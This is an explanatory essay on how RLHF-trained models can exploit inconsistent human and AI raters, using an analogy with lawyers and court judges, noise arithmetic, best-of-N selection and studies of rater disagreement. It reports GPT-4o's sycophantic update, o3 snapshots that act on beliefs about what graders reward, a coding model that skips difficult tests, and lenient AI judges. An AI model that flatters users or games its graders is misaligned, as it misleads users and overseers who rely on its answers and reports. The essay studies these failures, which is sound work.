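# When AI advocates learn to please inconsistent human judges

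## Advocates, judges and how AI models are trained on verdicts

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human verdicts. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model's position is a little like a lawyer's, since success for both depends on the approval of whoever decides.

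Suppose a lawyer has appeared before the judge who will hear her case, and remembers that long briefs irritate him and hardship moves him. She cuts her brief by half and puts her client's illness on the first page. This improves her chances, although the facts and the law have not changed. Training can affect a language model in a similar way. The people who rate its outputs, by scoring or comparing them, tend to choose the longer of two answers and the one that agrees with what the user already believes. After many thousands of such choices, the model writes longer answers and agrees more often, though its answers may be no more accurate than before.

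Something like this happened in ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the model GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment). The updated model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

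The lawyer benefited from one man's peculiarities, while GPT-4o's training responded to a preference that a great many users share. Both the lawyer and GPT-4o are advocates here, meaning anyone or anything rewarded for a favourable verdict. A judge is whoever gives the verdict, whether in court or at a rating screen. Judges disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions. When does that inconsistency help an advocate whose case is no better?

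### From comparisons to a score

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF draws on economics, philosophy and control theory. The online edition, the RLHF Book, describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. It starts with a model that can only continue text. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, such a model supplies the name and then continues into old news items and facts about the calendar. Developers first fine-tune the model on well-written questions and answers so that it replies like an assistant, and then collect comparisons between answers.

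A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out a tie. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that developers usually reduce the mark to a plain choice of one answer over the other before training. That choice shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong. Developers accept this because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and because nobody knows how to write human preferences down as a formula.

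Many raters are professionals whom developers hire through data vendors. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. Ordinary users also supply verdicts when they pick the better of two replies shown in an app. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do for the company.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single number and stands in for the raters from then on. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

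P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers and e is about 2.718. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give an even chance, and as the gap widens, the chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer approaches 100%. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.9, the gap is 1.1, e^(−1.1) is about one third, and the formula gives 1 / 1.33, or 75%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.9 have the same gap, so they also give 75%.

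Fitting runs this calculation backwards. If 75 raters in 100 choose A, the gap that makes their choices most probable is the natural logarithm of 75/25, which is again about 1.1. A real reward model is a language model fine-tuned to output a score, rather than a table of scores. It learns which features of a text go with being chosen, so it can score answers that no rater has seen. For the same reason, if length or agreement often goes with being chosen, either can raise the score by itself.

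Representing a rater's preferences with one number per answer is a strong assumption. Its theoretical support comes from a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which showed that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms behaves as if maximizing a single quantity. One of these axioms, transitivity, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* states plainly that raters fit the theorem badly. Their preferences drift during the work, depend on framing, can be circular when the material is complex, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one.

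### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers give the language model a large set of prompts, let it write answers, score them, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They usually add a penalty for straying from the starting model, since the score is only a stand-in for what people want and training can push it too far. In the standard form that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, training maximizes

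average score − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities for its answers differ from the old one's. The number β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to one. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, and A scores 1.1 higher, then with β at 1 the trained model writes A about three times as often as B. A larger β widens this gap, which can amplify a leaning already present in the scores, though Shapira and colleagues stress that training harder towards the score does not create one.

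RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Developers also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. Such a program can be badly specified, but mood and taste in prose don't affect its verdicts. Inconsistent judges matter most where no such program exists, as with advice, tone, essays and much of what people mean by a helpful reply.

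A reward model can also be used without training the language model. In best-of-N, the language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Lambert's *Rejection Sampling* gives an example in which four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is chosen. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the language model on the chosen answers. The more expensive "Pro" versions of chatbots often use techniques related to best-of-N.

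A single answer has a 10% chance of scoring in the top tenth of the scores the model typically gets. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though the typical answer is no better. Picking the highest-scoring answer helps the user if the score tracks quality, but if the score rises with flattery, the user gets the most flattering answer of the ten.

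Some verdicts come from an AI judge, a language model that receives the question, one or more answers and written criteria, and returns a grade or a choice. Developers can change an AI judge by rewriting its instructions, whereas changing a reward model takes new data and retraining. AI judges appeal to developers largely because they cost less than human judges. Many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons altogether, Lambert reports, and the mix of human and AI verdicts behind the latest models is not public. AI judges have biases too. Anthropic found, for example, that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when the prompt said that a Claude model had written them.

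### Bias and noise

Five judges might give scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 to an essay that deserves 6 out of 10. These scores are noisy because the judges disagree, but their average is right. If all five gave it 8, they would be consistent but wrong. An error that most judges make in the same direction is a shared bias, and averaging does not remove it, even with more judges who have the same taste. Real panels usually show some noise and some shared bias.

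An advocate can exploit a bias that judges share without knowing who is judging. If nearly every reader overrates confident prose, a writer can sound confident in every essay. Noise is harder to exploit. A writer who draws one judge at random from the first panel, and knows nothing about any of them, is as likely to get a 4 as an 8. To benefit from noise, the writer must be able to choose the judge, tailor the essay to a judge whose tastes are known, or resubmit it and keep the best mark. Which of these works depends on whether judges differ in leniency, differ in taste, or vary individually from one day to the next.

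When the verdict is simply pass or fail, however, noise can help a weak case, even if the advocate does nothing. With a pass mark of 7, the essay fails with any judge who marks it correctly but passes with two of the five noisy judges. Noise also makes some strong cases fail in the same way, and it gives an advocate no reason to write differently.

Telling the two apart is harder in real ratings than in the example. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF relies on the assumption that disagreement among raters is mostly random error, which pooling removes. They looked at two sets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and left out the most inconsistent raters. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters who were merely noisy should have left the averages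 roughly unchanged, so at least some of the inconsistency leans in one direction. How much of the shift is error is less certain, because removing people also changes whose values are left in the sample. Ghafouri and colleagues expect steadier preferences where one answer is clearly better.

### How far the comparison with courts goes

Lawyers in court and AI models trained on human ratings have similar incentives. A court's verdict stands in for justice, and a rater's choice stands in for a good answer. The lawyer and the model are both rewarded based on the judge's decision, so either can gain by swaying the judge without improving the case.

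The comparison between lawyers and models is looser on how they learn. A lawyer reads a handful of past rulings, forms a theory of the judge and plans around it. A model in training receives many scores, each of which changes it slightly, and it may develop a habit that suits its judges without planning to or representing them at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. Reward-seeking, which the paper contrasts with this kind of habit, is much closer to what the lawyer does, because the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

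To measure it, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward one style of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers a second style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its own graders reward, the graders' preference is driving the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on successive snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model and found that the grader's influence tended to grow as training went on. In a separate test, a late snapshot answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and also shown a stray note indicating that a grader rewarded even ones.

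These were unfinished models without safety training, and the invented graders were automated, so the result does not carry over directly to human raters. But it shows that a model can come to act on beliefs about its judge. An advocate can also benefit from its judges without such beliefs, since it only needs a habit that scores well.

Courts also have an opposing party. When the lawyer puts her client's illness on page one, counsel for the other side can tell the judge what that page leaves out. Most rating tasks have nobody in that role. A rater sees two answers, but they often come from the same model or closely related ones, and neither responds to the other. If both repeat the user's mistake, the rater has to notice it without help.

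When users rate replies with thumbs-up buttons, the judge is often an interested party, because the user who holds the mistaken belief also rates the reply to it. Lambert reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Separating the two roles is hardly practical in a long conversation, because the conversation has to continue in real time, usually from whichever answer the rater chose.

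## Three kinds of inconsistency and what each allows an advocate to do

An advocate can use a rater's consistent preference for longer answers, but it can do very little with a low mark she gave because she was tired, unless she can be shown the same answer again after a rest. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as variability in judgments that should be identical, and distinguish between inconsistencies like these two.

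Level noise is the difference in overall leniency between judges, as when one hands down longer sentences than another whatever the case. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in which features of a case sway each judge. Vasant Dhar's review in the Los Angeles Review of Books gives the example of a very lenient judge who is extremely severe towards repeat offenders, and another who is harsh towards people who prey on the elderly. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's verdicts on the same case at different times, caused by mood, weather or tiredness.

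System noise is the total disagreement about the same cases. The first line below is the book's formula for it, as given in *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), an editorial for cancer doctors. The second line divides pattern noise in the same way.

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Each term is a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The squares add up because the sources of noise are independent.

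Suppose two judges, Adams and Baker, each sentence two robbers. The table shows the average sentence each judge would give if the same case came up many times.

| | Repeat offender | First offender | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 10 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| Baker | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Average for the case | 7 years | 3 years | 5 years |

The judges' averages lie one year either side of 5, so level noise is 1 year. If Adams were a year harsher than average on everyone, Adams's sentences would be 8 and 4 years. They are 10 and 2, so each is two years off. Baker's sentences are also two years away from what leniency alone would predict, so stable pattern noise is 2 years. Suppose also that a judge's sentences vary around that judge's own average for that case with a standard deviation of 1 year, which is occasion noise. The squares of the three figures, 1, 4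 and 1, add up to 6, so system noise is the square root of 6, or about 2.4 years.

The first offender's lawyer should want Adams, even though Adams is the harsher judge on average. A lawyer who knew only the two averages would choose Baker, and her client could then expect 4 years instead of 2. According to *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, Kahneman and his co-authors say that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise and that most pattern noise is stable. If they are right, an advocate generally learns more from a judge's tastes than from the judge's overall record.

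The same kind of table works for AI. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) treated the people who label test questions as the judges and the questions as the cases. If each person labels each question only once, occasion noise is hard to tell apart from stable taste. To separate them, the same person has to judge the same case more than once. Dhar, who teaches at New York University, graded each of 120 student projects twice after reading the book, hoping he would not remember the grade he gave the first time.

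Some differences between judges are not mistakes. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, and that *Noise* is about organizations that want to speak with one voice. The Michigan review objects that defining noise as unwanted from the start avoids the question of who decides what is unwanted, and questions why lenient judges should count as the noisy ones rather than average judges. The objection has some force for AI ratings, where one user may want a brief answer and another a thorough one, and both may be right about what suits them. An advocate can exploit a difference by the same arithmetic whether or not the difference is a mistake. Whether the result is bad depends on whether the advocate has served a real preference or only won approval for a weaker case.

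### Choosing the judge, tailoring the case and trying again

Which tactic works for an advocate depends on the kind of inconsistency. In the examples below, the merits of the case never change and the average approval rate is always 50%.

**Choosing the judge.** Suppose three judges approve 20%, 50% and 80% of similar cases. An advocate who can choose the judge will pick the third and win 80% of the time, compared with 50% if judges are assigned at random. This is forum selection, and it exploits level noise, the differences between judges' average approval rates. The gain is smaller when the judges are closer together. If they approved 40%, 50% and 60%, choosing the judge would raise the rate only to 60%.

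Leniency helps an advocate whose case must pass a fixed standard, but it doesn't affect a comparison. A rater who adds two points to both answers still prefers the same one. Arbuzov (2026) notes in *Decision System Engineering* that when the same judges score every model on a leaderboard, a bias that raises all the scores equally cannot change the winner, but a bias towards particular models can. Since RLHF relies mostly on comparisons, an advocate in training has little to gain from raters who are generous to everyone, but it can gain from appealing to their tastes.

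**Tailoring the case.** Suppose one judge approves 80% of cases written in a plain style and 20% of those in an emotional style, and another judge does the reverse. If half of all cases come in each style, both judges approve 50% overall, so there is no level noise and no lenient judge to look for. An advocate who knows which judge will decide, and matches the style to that judge, wins 80% of the time.

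If an advocate identifies the judge's taste correctly with probability p, the approval rate is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. An advocate who is right three times in four wins approval in 65% of cases, while one who is guessing wins it in 50%. An advocate who is usually wrong about the judge does worse than one who ignores the judge.

An advocate can also benefit from forum selection when judges' tastes are stable. If it can write only in the emotional style but can choose the judge, picking the one who likes that style also gives 80%.

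When a judge decides at random, an advocate can win more often by resubmitting the same case, without knowing anything about the judge. If the judge has a 50% chance of approving each submission, regardless of earlier decisions, and the advocate gets three tries and needs only one approval, the chance of three refusals is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The advocate therefore wins 87.5% of the time.

Trying again doesn't help at all against another judge who also approves half of all cases, but by a fixed rule that gives the same case the same answer every time. Three tries are then no more likely to win approval than one. Approval rates don't distinguish the two judges. In a computer simulation, *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* found that randomness within individual decision-makers cancelled out over many encounters and left overall outcomes no more variable. The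 paper disputes the idea that noise in a whole system is easy to trace to its sources. To find out whether a second try is worthwhile, an advocate has to look at repeated verdicts on the same case.

A second try helps more before a different judge than before the same one, because the new judge may be more lenient or have different tastes. Take the judges who approve 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and suppose each makes every decision independently at that rate. An advocate who draws one of them at random and tries that judge three times wins 78.5% of the time on average, because sometimes all three tries go to the strictest judge. An advocate who tries each judge once wins with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 92%. That is higher than the 80% from one try before the most lenient judge, and the advocate doesn't need to know which judge that is.

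A reward model gives the same text practically the same score every time, so resubmitting an unchanged answer achieves nothing. AI judges can vary from one run to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributed 44.7% of the variance in one set of scores to differences between repeated runs on the same question. An advocate may gain more by switching judges than by resubmitting to the same one, since in *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, scores from three AI judges spread two to four times as widely as one judge's repeated scores.

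### One random judge and one try

If the advocate gets only one try before a randomly drawn judge it knows nothing about, its chance of approval is 50% in all three cases. With judges whose approval rates are 20%, 50% and 80%, this is the average of the three rates. With the two judges of opposite tastes, it is the average of 80% and 20%, whichever style the advocate uses. The judge who tosses a coin approves half the time by definition.

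Making the judges more inconsistent does not by itself help the advocate. If they approved 0%, 50% and 100% of cases, the outcome would depend almost entirely on which judge was drawn, and many people would call that unfair, but the advocate's chance of approval would still be 50%. The earlier essay with a pass mark of 7 did gain from noise without any move by the advocate, because the noise raised the average approval rate of a weak case. These examples hold the average at 50%, which excludes that effect, so all the gains in them come from what the advocate does.

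### Picking the best of N by a noisy score

Best-of-N chooses among different answers rather than resubmitting the same one, which AI developers seldom do. Some answers are better than others, so this selection improves quality somewhat, but it also favours answers that the judge happened to overrate.

To see how much of the gain is real, suppose that each answer's score is its true quality plus an error:

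score = quality + error

Quality varies from answer to answer with standard deviation σ_Q, and the error varies with standard deviation σ_E. Both follow a bell curve, both average zero, and the error has nothing to do with the quality. The variances then add, so the standard deviation of the scores is

σ_S = √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

The highest of N independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, some number of standard deviations above the mean. Call that number κ. It is about 1.54 for N = 10. The winning answer's score therefore beats the average by

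apparent gain = κ × σ_S

Only part of that lead is quality. An answer that scores 2 points above average might be 2 points better with no error, 1 point better with an error of 1, or no better with an error of 2. When quality and error have equal variance, the lead is on average half quality and half error. In general the share that is quality is

h² = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

and so

real gain = h² × κ × σ_S

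Hu and Tang (2026) derive a somewhat more general form of this result in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They point out that it is the breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. Statisticians call the overestimate the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

With equal variances, and with the standard deviation of quality as the unit, σ_S is √2, or about 1.41, and h² is one half. For ten candidates the apparent gain is 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18, and the real gain is about 1.09. Half of the apparent gain is illusory, and the same is true for any other number of candidates:

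| Candidates | Apparent gain | Real gain | Gain with an error-free judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |

The chosen answer out of ten is still 1.09 units better than a random one, although an error-free judge's choice would have been 1.54 units better than random. As the judge gets noisier, the winner's score rises but its actual quality falls. If the error has four times the variance of quality, the apparent gain for ten candidates rises to 3.44 units and the real gain falls to 0.69.

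When the candidates are equally good, the winner's whole lead is error. Arbuzov calculates the effect for a leaderboard of 20 equally good models scored by a single judge. If the judge has moderate tastes for particular models and somewhat larger occasion noise, the winner's score is 2.09 too high on a log-odds scale, so the judge overestimates the winner's odds of success by a factor of about eight.

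The error in these formulas includes consistent bias as well as occasion noise. A reward model that overrates long answers makes the same mistake each time it scores the same text, but across ten answers of different lengths the size of the mistake varies, so it can determine which one is chosen. In a single best-of-ten choice, this bias does about as much harm as random error. It does more harm when training follows, because a model can learn to write long answers but can't learn which answers a judge will overrate by chance. After training, the model's typical answer is overrated in the way that only a selected answer was before.

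Hu and Tang also measured the winner's curse in AI systems that try to improve themselves. In their main experiments, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, producing four versions per round, and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a short test. The test served as the judge, since its questions happened to suit some versions more than others. When the test had 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate check across nine settings, their theory predicted the fraction of the winner's advantage that was real with an average error of 0.06.

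Those experiments also show how choosing by score can make a system worse. The formulas above compare the winner with the average candidate, but if that average is worse than the current system, the winner may be too. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were improvements. If a proposed change lowers true performance by one standard deviation of the measurement error, a rule that accepts any higher score will still accept it about 16% of the time. When accepted, the change appears on average to be a gain of about half a standard deviation.

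The stricter rules that Hu and Tang tested did not reliably do better over whole runs. One possible reason is that a version that scores well by luck is hard to replace, since later versions have to beat its inflated score on the same questions. This keeps out many harmful changes and perhaps some useful ones. Longer tests led to larger real gains on the task of sorting questions by type, but not on school mathematics.

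### When an advocate can exploit inconsistency

An advocate can exploit inconsistency only when the variation is predictable or repeatable, the advocate has a choice, and the favourable verdict counts.

Leniency and stable tastes last from one case to the next, so an advocate can learn to predict them. Occasion noise is mostly unpredictable, but an advocate who can ask again does not need to predict it. A rater's bad mood on one afternoon may change a verdict as much as a lasting taste would, but an advocate can't exploit it without knowing about the mood or being able to get another verdict on the same answer.

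The choice may be of judge, presentation or which attempt to keep, and the advocate need not make it deliberately. In best-of-N, a few lines of code make the choice, and in RLHF the training procedure makes it for the model. If the prompt gives no sign of who will rate the answer, training can favour what raters like on average, but the model cannot tailor its answer to each rater.

Whether a favourable verdict counts depends on how verdicts are combined. The advocate who faced a coin-tossing judge three times won 87.5% of the time because one approval was enough. The chance would fall to 50% if two of the three verdicts had to be favourable, and to 12.5% if all three did. The rules also matter when a developer reports the quality of a best-of-ten answer. If answer quality and scoring error have equal variances, the winning score shows an average gain of 2.18. If the developer has the winner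 scored again with an independent error, the expected gain is 1.09.

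## How much court judges, human raters and AI judges disagree

The invented judges in the earlier examples approved 20%, 50% and 80% of cases. Some real judges differ by more than that, but judges hear different cases, which can make them look more different than they are. The simplest solution is to give many judges the same case. In a 1981 study that *Noise* describes, 208 US federal judges each chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. All 208 chose prison in only 3 of the 16. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and system noise was 3.4 years.

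Level noise and pattern noise contributed equally, at about 2.4 years each. Differences in judges' overall harshness therefore accounted for about half the variance between their sentences for the same case. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the pattern noise figure includes occasion noise. A written summary leaves out the lawyers, the defendant and the hearing, so the spread in real courtrooms may be larger or smaller.

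### Asylum judges in the same building

Court records cover real decisions, but usually only one judge decides each case, so researchers have to compare judges' averages. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and 88% before another in the same building. Half of the Miami judges granted Colombians asylum at rates more than 50% above or below the court's average. Asylum officers at regional offices differed too. In one region, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68%.

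Comparing applicants from one country rules out nationality as the cause of the gaps, but one judge might still see more applicants who have lawyers, for example. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, adjusted for several such differences in a 2008 report and still found large gaps. In 14 of the 19 courts it studied, people who had applied for asylum before the government tried to deport them were at least four times as likely to win with the court's most generous judge as with its strictest.

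More recent figures appear in TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024). TRAC, a nonprofit research project, calculated how often each judge denied asylum over the six years to September 2024. These are five of the 66 courts:

| Court | Judges | Lowest denial rate | Highest denial rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 50 | 1.3% | 91.6% | 90.3 |
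| New York | 79 | 3.2% | 92.6% | 89.4 |
| El Paso | 5 | 14.7% | 81.0% | 66.3 |
| Houston | 23 | 70.9% | 100.0% | 29.1 |
| Tucson | 5 | 55.6% | 71.7% | 16.1 |

Judges are easier to compare within the same court than across cities. Comparing a San Francisco judge with one in Houston would be misleading, because applicants from different countries settle in different cities and nationality strongly affects the outcome. The agency that runs the immigration courts says each court assigns its cases at random. If so, every judge in a court with a large caseload receives roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, and a large gap between two judges' denial rates must come from differences between the judges.

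Luck still affects the denial rate of a judge with few cases, so TRAC includes only judges who decided at least 100. Suppose 50 identical judges each decided 100 cases, with a 50% chance of denial in each. Luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 22 percentage points between the highest and lowest denial rates, compared with the 90-point gap in San Francisco.

This reasoning is weaker for courts that now use specialized dockets, which send particular kinds of cases to particular judges instead of a random mix. A judge who gets mostly weak claims will deny a larger share than colleagues do, without being any stricter. TRAC publishes the nationalities in each judge's caseload and the share of applicants with lawyers, which helps readers check for this, but neither figure measures how strong the claims were. Some of San Francisco's 90 points may come from differences in caseload, but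 TRAC does not estimate how many.

The gap between the two most extreme judges also exaggerates the usual difference between colleagues. A court with 50 judges is more likely than a court with five to include someone very unusual. Court size only partly explains why the gap differs between courts, however, since El Paso and Tucson both had five judges.

Denial rates also hide some disagreement, because judges with opposite tastes can have the same overall rate. Asylum records show level noise clearly, but they show judges' tastes only when researchers break the cases down by type. They show almost nothing about occasion noise, because a judge rarely decides the same claim twice.

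### Raters who contradict themselves

Occasion noise is easier to test in people who rate AI outputs, because a researcher can show them the same output again. But the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely have one person rate the same output twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms instead. In PRISM, people score AI replies from conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100.

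Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, about 55% were inconsistent.

The PRISM percentages probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. The prompts in each pair had to be nearly the same, but the replies did not, and a person who gives different scores to different replies may like one of them more. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and only 44 of those had both replies from the same model.

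The 44 remaining cases are real contradictions, with scores 35 points apart on average. One rater scored the same reply to a greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that in 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, the rater had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one. In another 14, the rater seemed to form an opinion on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. In four cases the rater seemed confused about the task, and in one the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

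These are the researchers' interpretations of the scores, since they could not observe what the raters were thinking. They also examined only contradictions, so the 44 cases do not show how often raters change their score when they see the same reply again.

PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that, in the researchers' view, made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 paired ratings, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. The share was 5% for harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, 22% for questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where one person's two scores were 100 and 0.

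An advocate would care more about the averages. The two questions about the app averaged 48 and 49, so the raters' increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. The two reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so anyone who wanted the request to seem less harmful could choose the lower-scoring wording without knowing who would rate it. Three pairs are too few to show how common such effects are. Some raters may also have had a reason to score the reactor requests differently, because one was about "ignoring alarms" and the other about suppressing automatic shutdown.

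### Do inconsistent raters lean one way?

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency to test whether unreliable raters also differ in their average verdicts. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by how much the same person's scores varied across random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the person's scores.

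The more consistent half of the raters, those with the lower ratios, gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. This figure is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents it as a shift in mean ratings caused by filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves are the same size and rated the same prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

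The paper's other main figure is that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This comes from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. An appendix lists 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half of the raters could vote, and 11 when only the less consistent half could, but it does not explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts.

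A high ratio is also weak evidence that a rater is unreliable. Someone who gives 90 to a graphic request about animal cruelty and 20 to a mild one will have widely varying scores within that theme because she noticed the difference between the requests. The simulation shows that a verdict can depend on which five people happen to vote, but not whether the people the filter removed were wrong.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures in 97 raters, and none had more than a small effect on the ratio. These traits would therefore be little help to developers trying to screen out inconsistent raters, or to advocates looking for them. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation that the traits left unexplained, and lasting differences between raters accounted for about a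 ninth.

Traits may still predict what a person likes or how lenient they are. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that grant rates in the immigration courts varied with the judge's gender and earlier career. An advocate who knows these traits may be able to guess a judge's leanings, even if the traits don't predict how consistent the judge is.

### A hypothesis about distressed raters

Occasion noise usually cancels out across many raters, because their moods vary independently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters who spend long periods reading about abuse or suicide might come to prefer replies that offer immediate validation and delay practical advice. If many of them work for the same vendor under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together instead of cancelling out, and checks for disagreement between raters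 would not detect the shift.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 20% of comparisons come from raters in this state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The overall rate rises by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions does not remove this increase. Variation within each person thus becomes a shared bias, and a model in training could benefit from it on every distressing prompt.

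If raters in the same group tend to make the same errors, a large workforce also provides less information than its size suggests. For groups of n people whose judgments have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent raters is effectively

N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where N is the total number of raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this gives about 48. The 0.1 is only an illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

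The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no results yet. Its evidence that rating work causes distress comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, whose tasks may differ a lot from comparing two replies. The most direct of its five predictions is that raters prefer validating replies more strongly the more disturbing content they have seen. Testing this requires records that only companies hold. The planned pilot would instead give 200 prompts to three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3, and check whether early, strong validation appears mostly on prompts about distress. The paper predicts this pattern, but distressed raters would be only one possible cause of it.

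### When people agree with one another

How much raters agree depends heavily on what someone asks them. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in the physical world handle risk, two experts independently checked 400 responses against specific criteria, such as whether the response had identified the source of danger. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.97 and 1.0. Kappa is a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

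kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of items and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

Researchers agreed far less about research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals that a Claude model had written, with four researchers scoring each one. When one researcher preferred a proposal to another, the others shared that preference only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their agreement with people outside the pair did not improve overall, and was 49% afterwards. It improved only where the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% before the discussion to 68% after.

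For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept strong-confidence preferences in which the two scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. A more common measure, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures are for pairs on which at least one expert had a clear preference, and agreement on ordinary pairs was much lower.

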